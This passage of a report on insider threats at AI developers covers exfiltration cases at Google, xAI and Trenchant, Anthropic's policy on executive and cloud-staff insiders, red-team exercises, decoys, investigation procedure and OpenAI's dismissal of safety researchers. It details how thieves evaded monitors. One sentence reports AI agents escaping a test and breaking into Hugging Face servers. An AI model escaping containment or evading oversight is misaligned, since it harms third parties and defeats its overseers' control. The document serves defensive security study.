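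In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, worth $500,000, and delivered the code days before a meeting with the FBI. On July 2 he told agents how an insider had most likely taken the code without setting off an alarm, and he later admitted that he had used that method himself. On August 6 the agents confronted him with payment receipts, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. All of this evidence came from the sales, and the published accounts don't mention any alert from Trenchant's own monitoring.

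Somebody other than Williams needed to read the records of his activity. Better protection of the logs would probably not have exposed him, because there is no sign that he altered any. An alarm on copying from the secure network to a portable drive might have caught the early thefts, provided it went to a person he didn't manage. The company could also have asked whether a general manager needed access to every log and every tool.

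For the later period, the most useful remedy would have been an investigator who reported to someone outside Trenchant, such as the parent company's board. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) points out that Williams ran the leak investigation himself and fired a developer. An independent investigation would have come too late to stop the first sales, in 2022 and 2023. But it might have prevented the sale in June 2025, eight months after the investigation began, and the firing of the developer, who says he was innocent.

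### What Anthropic recommends about chief executives

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers of very advanced AI be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with compartments, controls or monitoring that stop staff, including the CEO and the most privileged technical employees, from getting around it.

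The passage about chief executives is mainly about misuse. An executive could use an internal model that has fewer restrictions than the public one, or have a model secretly modified, without removing any files from the company. A separate recommendation, for security roughly at RAND's SL4, covers theft of weights. Some measures would help against both, such as logs that executives can't have deleted and approvals they can't overrule.

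Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the recommendation applied only once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Under Version 3.4, it applies if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. The wording about chief executives stayed the same.

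Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendation on its own. If it had clear evidence that it was ahead of every competitor, it would hold itself to something similar and delay development if necessary. Its own plan is the "eyes on everything" project, which is meant to detect concerning behavior by insiders. The plan doesn't exempt executives, but it doesn't specify who would review an alert about an executive.

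The policy lets staff report suspected breaches of it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

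The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also give final approval to Anthropic's risk reports, which assess protections that are supposed to cover them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the reports afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

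### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Copies of Anthropic's weights are held in cloud data centers whose administrators work for other companies. In November 2025 an outside critic argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The version then in force promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams but made an exception for sophisticated insiders. The critic took "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic, so the promise would cover an espionage team at a cloud provider. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team if it had an executive's backing and physical access to the machines.

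Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that its ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where it deploys models, with no exceptions for cloud partners, but couldn't discuss specific partners. Another Anthropic employee argued that the critic's scenario was outside the policy's scope. This employee counted anyone with authorized access as an insider, whoever employs them, because such people are hard to defend against for the same reasons everywhere.

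Much of the dispute is over the policy's definition of sophisticated insiders as people with access to "systems that process model weights". A data-center manager may be able to reach those systems without having permission to use the weights. The critic thought a broad reading might exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee answered that the exception was for people with authorized access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic. The employee didn't know why the policy used the broader wording and offered to push for a clearer version.

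This answer narrows the exception and so makes Anthropic's promise more demanding, because Anthropic must then protect against a technician who can reach the machines but has no right to the weights. The employee's impression was that it does. Defenders of the cloud companies point out that Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't open customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated secure hardware. Outsiders can't settle the question because the arrangements with partners are confidential.

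Under either definition, Anthropic has limited ability to monitor these people itself, so it relies on the provider's logs and on the provider's willingness to report its own staff, possibly including executives.

### Who watches the final watcher

Having teams watch each other is more practical than adding another reviewer at the top, whom nobody would review. The audit team can read the security team's records, while the security team logs every search the audit team makes. A thief on one team would then need an accomplice on the other.

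The two teams must also be independent. Suppose 1 percent of people would cover up a theft. If a cover-up needs two people who have no influence over each other, the chance that both would take part is 1 in 10,000. But if one executive can give orders to both, a single dishonest person may be enough, and the chance rises back to about 1 percent. Separate teams therefore add little protection against an executive who sets both teams' budgets and decides who gets promoted.

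People outside the company are harder for an executive to control. Anthropic's policy provides for its risk reports to be reviewed by outsiders who can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can also request a review.

At least one outside reviewer has publicly contradicted the company it reviewed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. However, METR relied partly on non-public material that Anthropic chose to share, and a company with something to hide could share less.

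Anthropic can also change the rules, which is why thezvi argues that "the central principle is trust". That is a fair description of a voluntary policy, although the board must approve changes and Anthropic must publish them. The company also plans to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review won't cover how well the protections work, so it wouldn't show whether a senior insider could take the weights.

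## Testing the controls against engineers who know them

An outside review can confirm that a company has a control and follows its own procedures. To find out whether the control would stop an employee, the company has to ask an employee to try to get past it. Engineers provide the hardest test because they learn how the controls behave by working with them every day.

### What an engineer learns about the controls

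Most engineers learn about the controls without meaning any harm. Someone whose upload triggers a warning learns that the company checks that route, and colleagues who complain about false alarms reveal what causes them.

A thief benefits most from knowing which channels the company's software doesn't monitor, because the software can't detect theft through them, however long it lasts. Knowing the threshold for an alert is less useful. The thief can keep each transfer below it, but a company that also adds up transfers over months may still notice.

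Engineers also know which reasons for access look normal. An outsider using a stolen account has to guess why someone might need a set of weights, while an engineer can name a real experiment.

In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests on data hidden in models' answers, attackers who knew the system's random seeds were much harder to catch.

Engineers' knowledge of the controls also has gaps. They may know that the company logs their uploads but not how long it keeps the logs or who might search them a year later.

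### What monitoring caught and missed in three cases

Two of these cases happened at Google and one at xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded. Linwei Ding's case has two rows because Google discovered a small upload first and the main theft three weeks later.

| Case | First taking | Discovery | Trigger | Status of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, main theft | May 21, 2022 | About December 29, 2023 | A tip from outside | Jury convicted him; he is appealing |
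| Linwei Ding, later upload | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 | Google's monitoring | Trial testimony |
| Google's Tensor chip files | August 2021 | July 2023 | Google's monitoring | Alleged |
| Xuechen Li at xAI | July 25, 2025 | By August 14, 2025 | Unclear | Alleged |

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers, so he had permission to read about the chips inside them. Prosecutors said he moved 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

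He uploaded 129 files on the first day, The Wire China reported from the trial. But the software that tracks uploads and downloads on Google's devices records six million events a day, so his files made up about one event in 46,500.

Google's data loss prevention system logged transfers to personal cloud accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). However, a Google security manager told the jury that the system decided what to flag using details such as a document's authors and original folder, which Ding's copies no longer had (Eslinger, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, 2026). Google's behavioral system, Facade, would probably not have helped either, because the files were relevant to Ding's own job.

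The monitoring did catch Ding once, in December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files, about 5 percent of what he had taken by then. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding denied he was leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

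Ding was in China during that call. Another employee was scanning Ding's badge at the California office to make it look as though he was at work. According to the indictment, Google's protections included an alarm that compares where an employee signs in with where their badge is scanned, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his own Chinese start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found evidence of the uploads, which it had held for up to 19 months.

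Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip, but it didn't lock his laptop until the next morning. By then he had been deleting files from it for about half an hour.

A jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. He was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned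 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the judge is right, Google should be more worried, because a better-organized thief would presumably have been harder to find.

The allegations in the Tensor case, which concerns chips for Google's phones, are unproven. One of the three defendants has pleaded not guilty, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) alleges that Samaneh Ghandali, a hardware engineer, sent more than 300 files to an outside messaging service over 23 months, about three a week. Google's software logged transfers to that service, but the company didn't detect hers until July 2023. It then revoked her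 access and dismissed her in September.

Google may have missed a chance to find those transfers a year earlier. In June 2022 its systems detected that Ghandali's sister, whose internship there had just ended, had copied internal files to a USB drive. She signed a statement saying she had deleted everything. Prosecutors allege that she had also sent more than 35 files to the same messaging service. If Google had searched for everything she had transferred, it might have discovered the service, and it might then have found Ghandali by searching for other people using it.

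Prosecutors also allege that after Google revoked Ghandali's access, she and her husband, who worked at another chip company, switched to photographing screens and captured hundreds over several months (U.S. Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). If that is true, they had learned from being detected which channel to avoid.

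Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and worked on components across its whole technology. The company alleges that he copied confidential files to personal storage three days before he resigned to join OpenAI (PPC Land, *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*) and tried to hide the copying (Engadget, *xAI sues an ex-employee for allegedly stealing trade secrets about Grok*).

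xAI says Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Particle.news' *xAI Sues Ex-Engineer Over Alleged Grok Trade‑Secret Theft Linked to OpenAI Job* dates the admission to August 14, which would mean that xAI discovered the copying within 20 days. That is much faster than Google managed with its two long-running cases, though still too late to keep the files inside the company. A court that issued a temporary order against Li found that xAI was likely to win its claim, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. That is a provisional judgment made before any trial.

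### Running an exercise

An exercise begins with a written statement of the theft the company wants to detect and the pass mark for detecting it. For example, an engineer on the training team takes 200 design documents over eight weeks, and security staff have to notice before the engineer has taken 20. Without a pass mark set in advance, almost any result can look like a success.

A trusted tester then attempts a mock theft using an ordinary engineer's account. The tester should know what an engineer knows after a few years in the job, so someone who recently did that job is a good choice. The person who built the monitoring would know too much about it, while an outside consultant would probably not know enough.

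The documents are invented but resemble real ones. Each has a unique mark so that the company can count the copies that left and confirm afterwards that it has deleted them all. To test the limits on outgoing traffic, the company can use a file of random numbers the same size as the model weights.

A few people outside the security team approve the exercise in writing and can stop it at any time. The analysts on duty don't know about it, since they would look harder if they did. Written approval protects the tester from an accusation of theft and makes it harder for a real thief to claim that a theft was a drill, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti.

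The company records the time of each stage of detection and response. These figures are invented and assume that the tester takes documents at a steady rate.

| Event | Days since the first copy | Documents out |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 9 | 32 |
| Analyst opens the alert | 12 | 43 |
| Company suspends the account | 13 | 46 |
| Investigators finish listing what left | 20 | 46 |

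The company detected the theft but failed the exercise because 32 documents had left before the first alert. Hiring more analysts might have saved 11 documents by removing the three-day wait. The company would have to improve the detection rule to meet the target of 20.

The last row matters as much as the first. Prosecutors say that in both Google cases, an early alert exposed only part of what had been taken. An exercise can test for this by having the tester use two separate routes and checking whether investigators who discover one also find the other.

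After fixing a gap, the company should run the exercise again with a different tester. It should also repeat old exercises after major changes to its software, because an update can disable a rule that used to work.

Google's exercise with Facade had some of these features, but the volunteers looked for material outside their own jobs, so it didn't cover a theft like Ding's.

Testers also differ from thieves. They won't lose their jobs if someone catches them, which may make them bolder, but professional testers may be more careful than many real thieves. A detection rate from exercises therefore applies to people who behave like the testers, so a company should use different kinds of testers.

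### How much ten exercises can prove

If a company runs ten exercises and detects seven, its estimated detection rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 93 percent.

That range covers the true detection rates that could plausibly produce the result. If the company's true rate were 35 percent, it would catch seven or more out of ten such thefts about 2.6 percent of the time. If the rate were 93 percent, it would catch seven or fewer about 2.8 percent of the time. The usual method sets the ends of the range where each of these chances is 2.5 percent.

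| Exercises | Detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |

Even ten detections out of ten would leave the lower end at 69 percent. It is just as hard to tell whether a fix worked. If the company's detection rate were still 70 percent, it would detect at least nine of the next ten thefts about 15 percent of the time, so detecting nine would not be strong evidence that its controls had improved.

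The calculation also assumes the exercises are independent. Ten attempts by one tester through one channel show little more than whether the company watches that channel.

A hundred exercises at two weeks of work each would take one person about four years. A large developer could staff that, but a small one might not be able to. Short automatic checks, such as sending out a harmless marked file every day, take much less work and can be run thousands of times. They test whether a rule still works, but not whether an analyst would accept a plausible excuse.

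A few exercises are more useful for finding gaps than for estimating the detection rate. If a tester gets 200 documents out and nobody notices, the company has learned that at least one route is open and can start closing it without a precise estimate.

### Honeytokens and what staff know about them

A honeytoken, or decoy, works only if the thief touches it. If a shared drive holds 10,000 files, 20 of them decoys, a thief who opens 200 files at random has about a 33 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. With 100 decoys, the chance would be about 87 percent.

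Real thieves don't choose files at random. Ding mostly copied material connected with his work, so a decoy among unfamiliar files might never have caught him. But two days after he resigned, he tried to open internal documents, including some he had no permission to view, and a decoy could have caught that kind of search.

No AI developer appears to have published how often its decoys catch anyone or how often innocent staff open them. False alarms should be rarer than those from behavioral scoring, but backup programs, search tools and coding agents that read an entire repository can also open the decoys. An analyst has to rule these out before approaching an employee.

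Decoys become less effective as staff learn where they are. If the thief in the example could recognize and avoid half of the 100 decoys, the chance of detection would fall from 87 to about 64 percent, and if the thief could avoid them all, it would fall to zero. An engineer who opens a decoy by accident and has to explain this to an analyst may warn colleagues about it. Staff can also identify a decoy over time because colleagues edit real files and mention them in messages but never use the fake one.

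Knowing that decoys exist helps a thief much less than knowing where they are, and may even discourage some people from looking around. A company can therefore tell its staff that it uses decoys, while changing them regularly. It should limit who knows their locations, even within the security team. Testers should not know the locations either, unless the company wants to measure what happens when someone does.

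### Secrecy against outside review

Keeping monitoring details secret protects less against engineers than against outsiders, because engineers learn many of those details at work. It also prevents review by independent experts, who might find faults in the controls.

An exercise in which a tester worked abroad while a colleague scanned the tester's badge could have exposed the weakness in Google's location alarm before Ding did. An outside reviewer who only read a list of the company's controls in 2023 would have found the alarm and might well have counted it as a strength.

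Court cases can also make controls public. Ding's trial revealed the names of two of Google's monitoring systems, how many events they record and what information one of them needed to flag a file. A developer that relies on keeping such details secret could lose that protection by taking a thief to court.

Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that an attacker knows everything about the method except the key. A developer can similarly plan its monitoring by assuming that its engineers know everything except a small set of details, such as thresholds, the locations of decoys and the dates of exercises, which it keeps secret and changes often.

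Outside reviewers can then test the controls under a confidentiality agreement. They could publish the results but withhold the routes that worked until the company has closed them. The reviewers should choose the scenarios, because the company could pick ones it expected to pass. Each reviewer becomes another person who knows where the company is weak, but a small team that works on the company's premises and takes no notes away would limit that risk. The remaining risk seems worth accepting to get figures that the company can't invent.

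A developer can also measure how much its controls depend on secrecy by running half of its exercises with testers who know the controls well and half with testers who know only what a new employee would. If it detects far fewer of the well-informed testers, its security depends on engineers not learning things they will probably learn within a few years. If it detects both groups at similar rates over enough exercises, it risks less by telling outsiders how the controls work.

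## Investigating an alert and deciding what to do

Investigators can clear a thief or punish an innocent person. Google's investigators questioned Linwei Ding, accepted his denial and closed the case, while L3Harris Trenchant fired a developer who says he was innocent. Most alerts are false, so a good procedure has to clear innocent people quickly as well as catch thieves.

AI developers publish almost nothing about how they investigate staff. The procedure described here is one reasonable design, not any company's practice.

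### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an engineer moves from a developer's chip team to its model-training team. Eight days later, the engineer's account downloads 2,300 files in one evening, and the behavior-monitoring software raises an alert.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Raw entries from at least two logs | Analyst on duty |
| Look for a work reason | Personnel records, team guides, duty rosters | Analyst on duty |
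| Preserve records | Activity that the analyst can't explain | Lead investigator |
| Read more records | A written request naming the question, records and dates | A lawyer or privacy officer outside the security team |
| Interview | A specific action that the records don't explain | Lead investigator and human resources |
| Restrict access | Signs that material is at risk now | Head of security |
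| Close the case | An explanation that someone has checked | Second reviewer |
| Discipline or call the police | Proof of the action and of the rule it broke | A panel from legal, human resources and another department |

The analyst first checks that the downloads happened as recorded. A download that fails and restarts can appear twice in a log, and a coding agent, rather than the engineer, may have copied the files. In this case, the code server and the laptop recorded the same number of downloads, and the connection came from the engineer's usual laptop.

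Personnel records show the recent transfer, and the new team's setup guide includes a step for copying three repositories, which account for 2,140 of the files. The other 160 are design documents from the chip team, which the engineer has left. The analyst can learn all this without telling anyone about the review. Asking the engineer's manager might be quicker, but the manager could remember the question when deciding on a promotion.

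The lead investigator then preserves the records. The company can copy the engineer's messages into sealed storage without anyone reading them, so copies survive if the engineer deletes the originals. A hash of each copy reveals any later change, and a custody record lists everyone who handled it.

The investigator needs separate approval to read those records. A good request is limited to a narrow question, such as whether any of the 160 documents left the laptop in the past eight days. The investigator can check this in device and network logs, without needing to read chat messages.

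Without such limits, an investigation can turn into a search for anything the person has done wrong. If each employee breaks a minor rule once a year on average, at random, a search of one person's past year has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one breach, and a search of three people's has a 95 percent chance. A breach found this way may be real, but it is weak evidence of the theft the company set out to investigate.

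The logs show no transfer out of the laptop, so the engineer keeps their access while two investigators ask about the documents. They first ask what the engineer was working on that evening, without revealing the evidence, because someone who knows the evidence can fit a story to it. The engineer says the chip team still needed handover notes. The investigators check this and find the former manager's request and the finished notes. Google skipped that kind of check in Ding's first case.

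Interviewers should ask about actions, not opinions. In 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, although it was unclear what they had leaked, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation. By his account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, interviewers asked at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. These questions couldn't have shown whether he had shared a document, and they gave him reason to think that his opinions were the real problem.

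If the logs had shown the engineer's documents going to a personal account, the company would have needed to restrict the engineer's access before the interview. It could have started with the most valuable material, such as model weights, and moved to paid leave if that wasn't enough. Each restriction should end after a few days unless someone renews it, since the company hasn't yet found that the person did anything wrong.

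The second reviewer accepts the engineer's explanation and closes the case. But the company should have removed the engineer's access to the chip team's documents on the day of the transfer, and it still has to fix that failure.

If the explanation had been false, the case would have gone to the panel. The panel should require stronger proof for a heavier penalty. A reasonable concern is enough for a reminder of the rules, but a dismissal for theft should rest on evidence that the employee, not someone else using the account, took specific material without permission.

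### Safeguards against accusing the wrong person

In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 staff, about 13 false alerts a year remained after a second review. If investigators wrongly found against one in 20 of the employees flagged, the company would punish an innocent person about every 18 months.

Hiding employees' names at the first review can reduce the influence of friendships, grudges and assumptions about nationality. The analyst sees a code instead of the employee's name, and a colleague outside the team reveals the name only when the case moves to an interview. This does little to protect someone with an unusual job, because the analyst may recognize them from the files alone.

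Investigators should have to enter a case number for every search. An auditor can then find searches that don't belong to any case, such as an analyst's search of a former partner's messages.

Before any interview, the investigator should also write down the most plausible innocent explanation and the evidence that would support it. For example, the engineer may have been finishing work for the old team, in which case there should be a request from the former manager. This gives the investigator a reason to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt.

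A second reviewer should read the records and this alternative explanation before learning what the first investigator concluded. If the reviewer catches nine in ten wrongful findings, the company would punish an innocent person about once every 15 years instead of once every 18 months. If both people rely on the same misleading log and the reviewer catches only half, the company would punish an innocent person about once every three years.

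Employees can't appeal effectively without knowing the accusation, so the company has to put in writing what it thinks the person did and which rule that broke. It may need to withhold details of its monitoring from the employee, but it can show them to the person who hears the appeal. That person should not report to anyone involved in the decision. Most US employees work "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss them without proving misconduct, so American developers mostly offer appeals by choice. In Britain, an official code tells employers to allow appeals, and a tribunal can increase an employee's compensation by up to 25 percent if the employer unreasonably ignores the code.

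Deleting the records of cleared cases stops an old suspicion from influencing a new investigation, but it can also hide a pattern, because a patient thief may cause several small alerts that each look harmless. A company can delete the interview notes and copied messages once the time for an appeal has passed, but keep the ordinary logs for their usual period. A later investigator could then still add up the downloads without being influenced by what a colleague had suspected. The company would have to suspend the deletion if it expected a lawsuit.

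### Checking whether alerts fall unevenly on groups of staff

Publicity about thefts on behalf of Chinese companies could make analysts quicker to suspect colleagues with ties to China. Software can also treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, for example by scoring night work as suspicious when some staff work at night because their partners are in distant time zones.

Someone outside the security team can check for this by comparing how often the company flags innocent people in each group. Suppose that 1,250 of the 5,000 staff come from abroad, and that the company flags and later clears 260 people in a year, 91 of them from abroad. The company has then flagged and cleared 7.3 percent of the foreign staff and 4.5 percent of the others. If the alerts were random, about 65 of the 260 would be foreign, and the chance of 91 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

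The next step is to compare people who do similar work, as in this invented breakdown.

| Job | Foreign staff flagged | Other staff flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 128 of 1,500 (8.5%) |
| Everyone else | 6 of 250 (2.4%) | 41 of 2,250 (1.8%) |

Nearly all of the gap in alert rates between foreign and other staff disappears when the company compares people in the same job, because more of the foreign staff are engineers, who move more files. The company could still treat the two groups differently after an alert, so it should also compare how often alerts lead to a search of messages, an interview or a suspension in each group.

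With only 13 interviews a year, a group that makes up a quarter of the staff should account for about three, but chance alone would produce five or more about one year in five. To get a larger sample, the company can pool several years of cases. It can also give reviewers as many invented case files as it needs, differing only in the employee's name and background.

The same comparison is worth making for employees who have raised safety concerns or deal with outside auditors, since managers may have other reasons to want them gone.

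### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked the outside evaluator METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

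OpenAI first accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including violations of its policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9 it said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had established the violations (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

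Press accounts based on the Journal's later reporting are more specific. The investigation began after a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly found the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

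The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and being the source of the Astra article. Each describes the dismissal differently.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out.

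Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she was given this access to help with recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote that he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

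The fired researchers made their case on October 8 in a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized" and making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

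### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rule each of them broke or how the company discovered the conduct. The investigation reportedly began with a news article, not an alert, but it is unclear how the company then identified these three people. OpenAI reportedly has a tool for tracing leaks, but none of these accounts mentions its use.

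Both sides' accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but used a channel or shared a detail that OpenAI hadn't approved. An evaluator can't investigate a break-in without internal information, so it matters a great deal whether anyone had clearly told him what he could share and through which channels.

Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check. A dated IT request would support it, and the mail system's logs could show whether she opened the executive's messages after making the request. Without that request, her leftover access looks much more suspicious. But as with the engineer who changed teams, access that a company forgot to remove doesn't show that anyone misused it.

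Using disappearing messages on Signal is weak evidence of a leak. If 80 percent of leakers and 40 percent of innocent safety researchers used them, finding the setting turned on would only double the odds that a researcher had leaked. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared an innocent person. A company can reasonably ban it for work conversations, but breaking that rule is a less serious offense than passing on secrets.

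Searching a personal phone is also far more intrusive than searching a work laptop, because the phone may hold messages to family, a lawyer or a journalist. California, where OpenAI is based, generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages and social media, but they may ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

None of these accounts mentions an appeal or a reviewer from outside OpenAI's management, although the company may have used either. It had an unusually strong reason to use an outside reviewer. Korbak was the contact for an auditor examining OpenAI's own failure, so even a fair decision by managers was likely to look like retaliation.

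On October 29, twenty US House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they asked what the three people OpenAI fired had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing technical secrets by naming the rules it believes each person broke and letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence.

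## What surveillance does to trust, morale and performance

Monitoring affects everyone at the company, not just the few people investigated after an alert. Staff who feel distrusted may work less well, leave or stop following the rules that protect the company's secrets.

Employers use security monitoring to detect theft and break-ins, and productivity tracking to measure how much people do. Some AI developers also want recordings of people at work to train their models. Most of the research covers productivity tracking in call centers and laboratories, so it applies only partly to security monitoring. An engineer may dislike software that logs every file copied to a USB drive, but the employer doesn't use that log to set daily targets.

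### What the averages show

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 63 studies from 1986 to 2022, covering 70 separate samples of people. It expresses each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
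|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Siegel and colleagues found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and that they broke more rules. They performed no better, although the researchers had expected a gain because an earlier meta-analysis had found one. The measure of rule-breaking, based on reports from employees themselves or their colleagues, includes wasting time online and mistreating coworkers, so it mostly covers behavior far less serious than stealing trade secrets.

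Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. They also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

A correlation doesn't show that monitoring caused the difference. A company may install monitoring because its staff already break rules, or it may monitor jobs that are stressful anyway. Laboratory experiments largely avoid this problem, and they found an average correlation of 0.00 between monitoring and stress, compared with 0.16 in real workplaces. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies underestimate the harm because a student folding paper airplanes for an experiment has no salary at stake. That is plausible, but some of the gap may also come from which jobs employers choose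 to monitor. Only one of the 11 samples on rule-breaking came from a laboratory.

### How large a correlation of 0.1 is

A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in stress between people. A small shift in average stress can still noticeably increase the number of people who are extremely stressed.

If half of a group is monitored, a correlation of r means that the averages of the two halves differ by 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations, which is 0.22 here. Suppose that stress follows a bell curve and that 10 percent of unmonitored staff have a serious problem with it. About 14 percent of monitored staff would then have one. At a company with 5,000 employees, monitoring everyone would raise the number from 500 to about 720, if monitoring caused the whole difference.

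Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects of monitoring probably have severe consequences, because people may be monitored for many hours a day over many years. But employees might also get used to it, and a correlation from a single survey can't show which happens.

Workplaces also differ widely around these averages. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across settings. If those correlations follow a bell curve, monitored people would be less stressed than unmonitored people in about 27 percent of settings, and the correlation would be above 0.2 in about 31 percent. How a company monitors people, and what work they do, may therefore matter more than whether it monitors them.

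### Why people react badly to monitoring

One explanation is that monitoring reduces autonomy. An engineer who would normally try an unusual fix may follow the standard procedure if someone could later ask about every step. According to theories of work stress, pressure does more harm when people have little control over how they respond to it.

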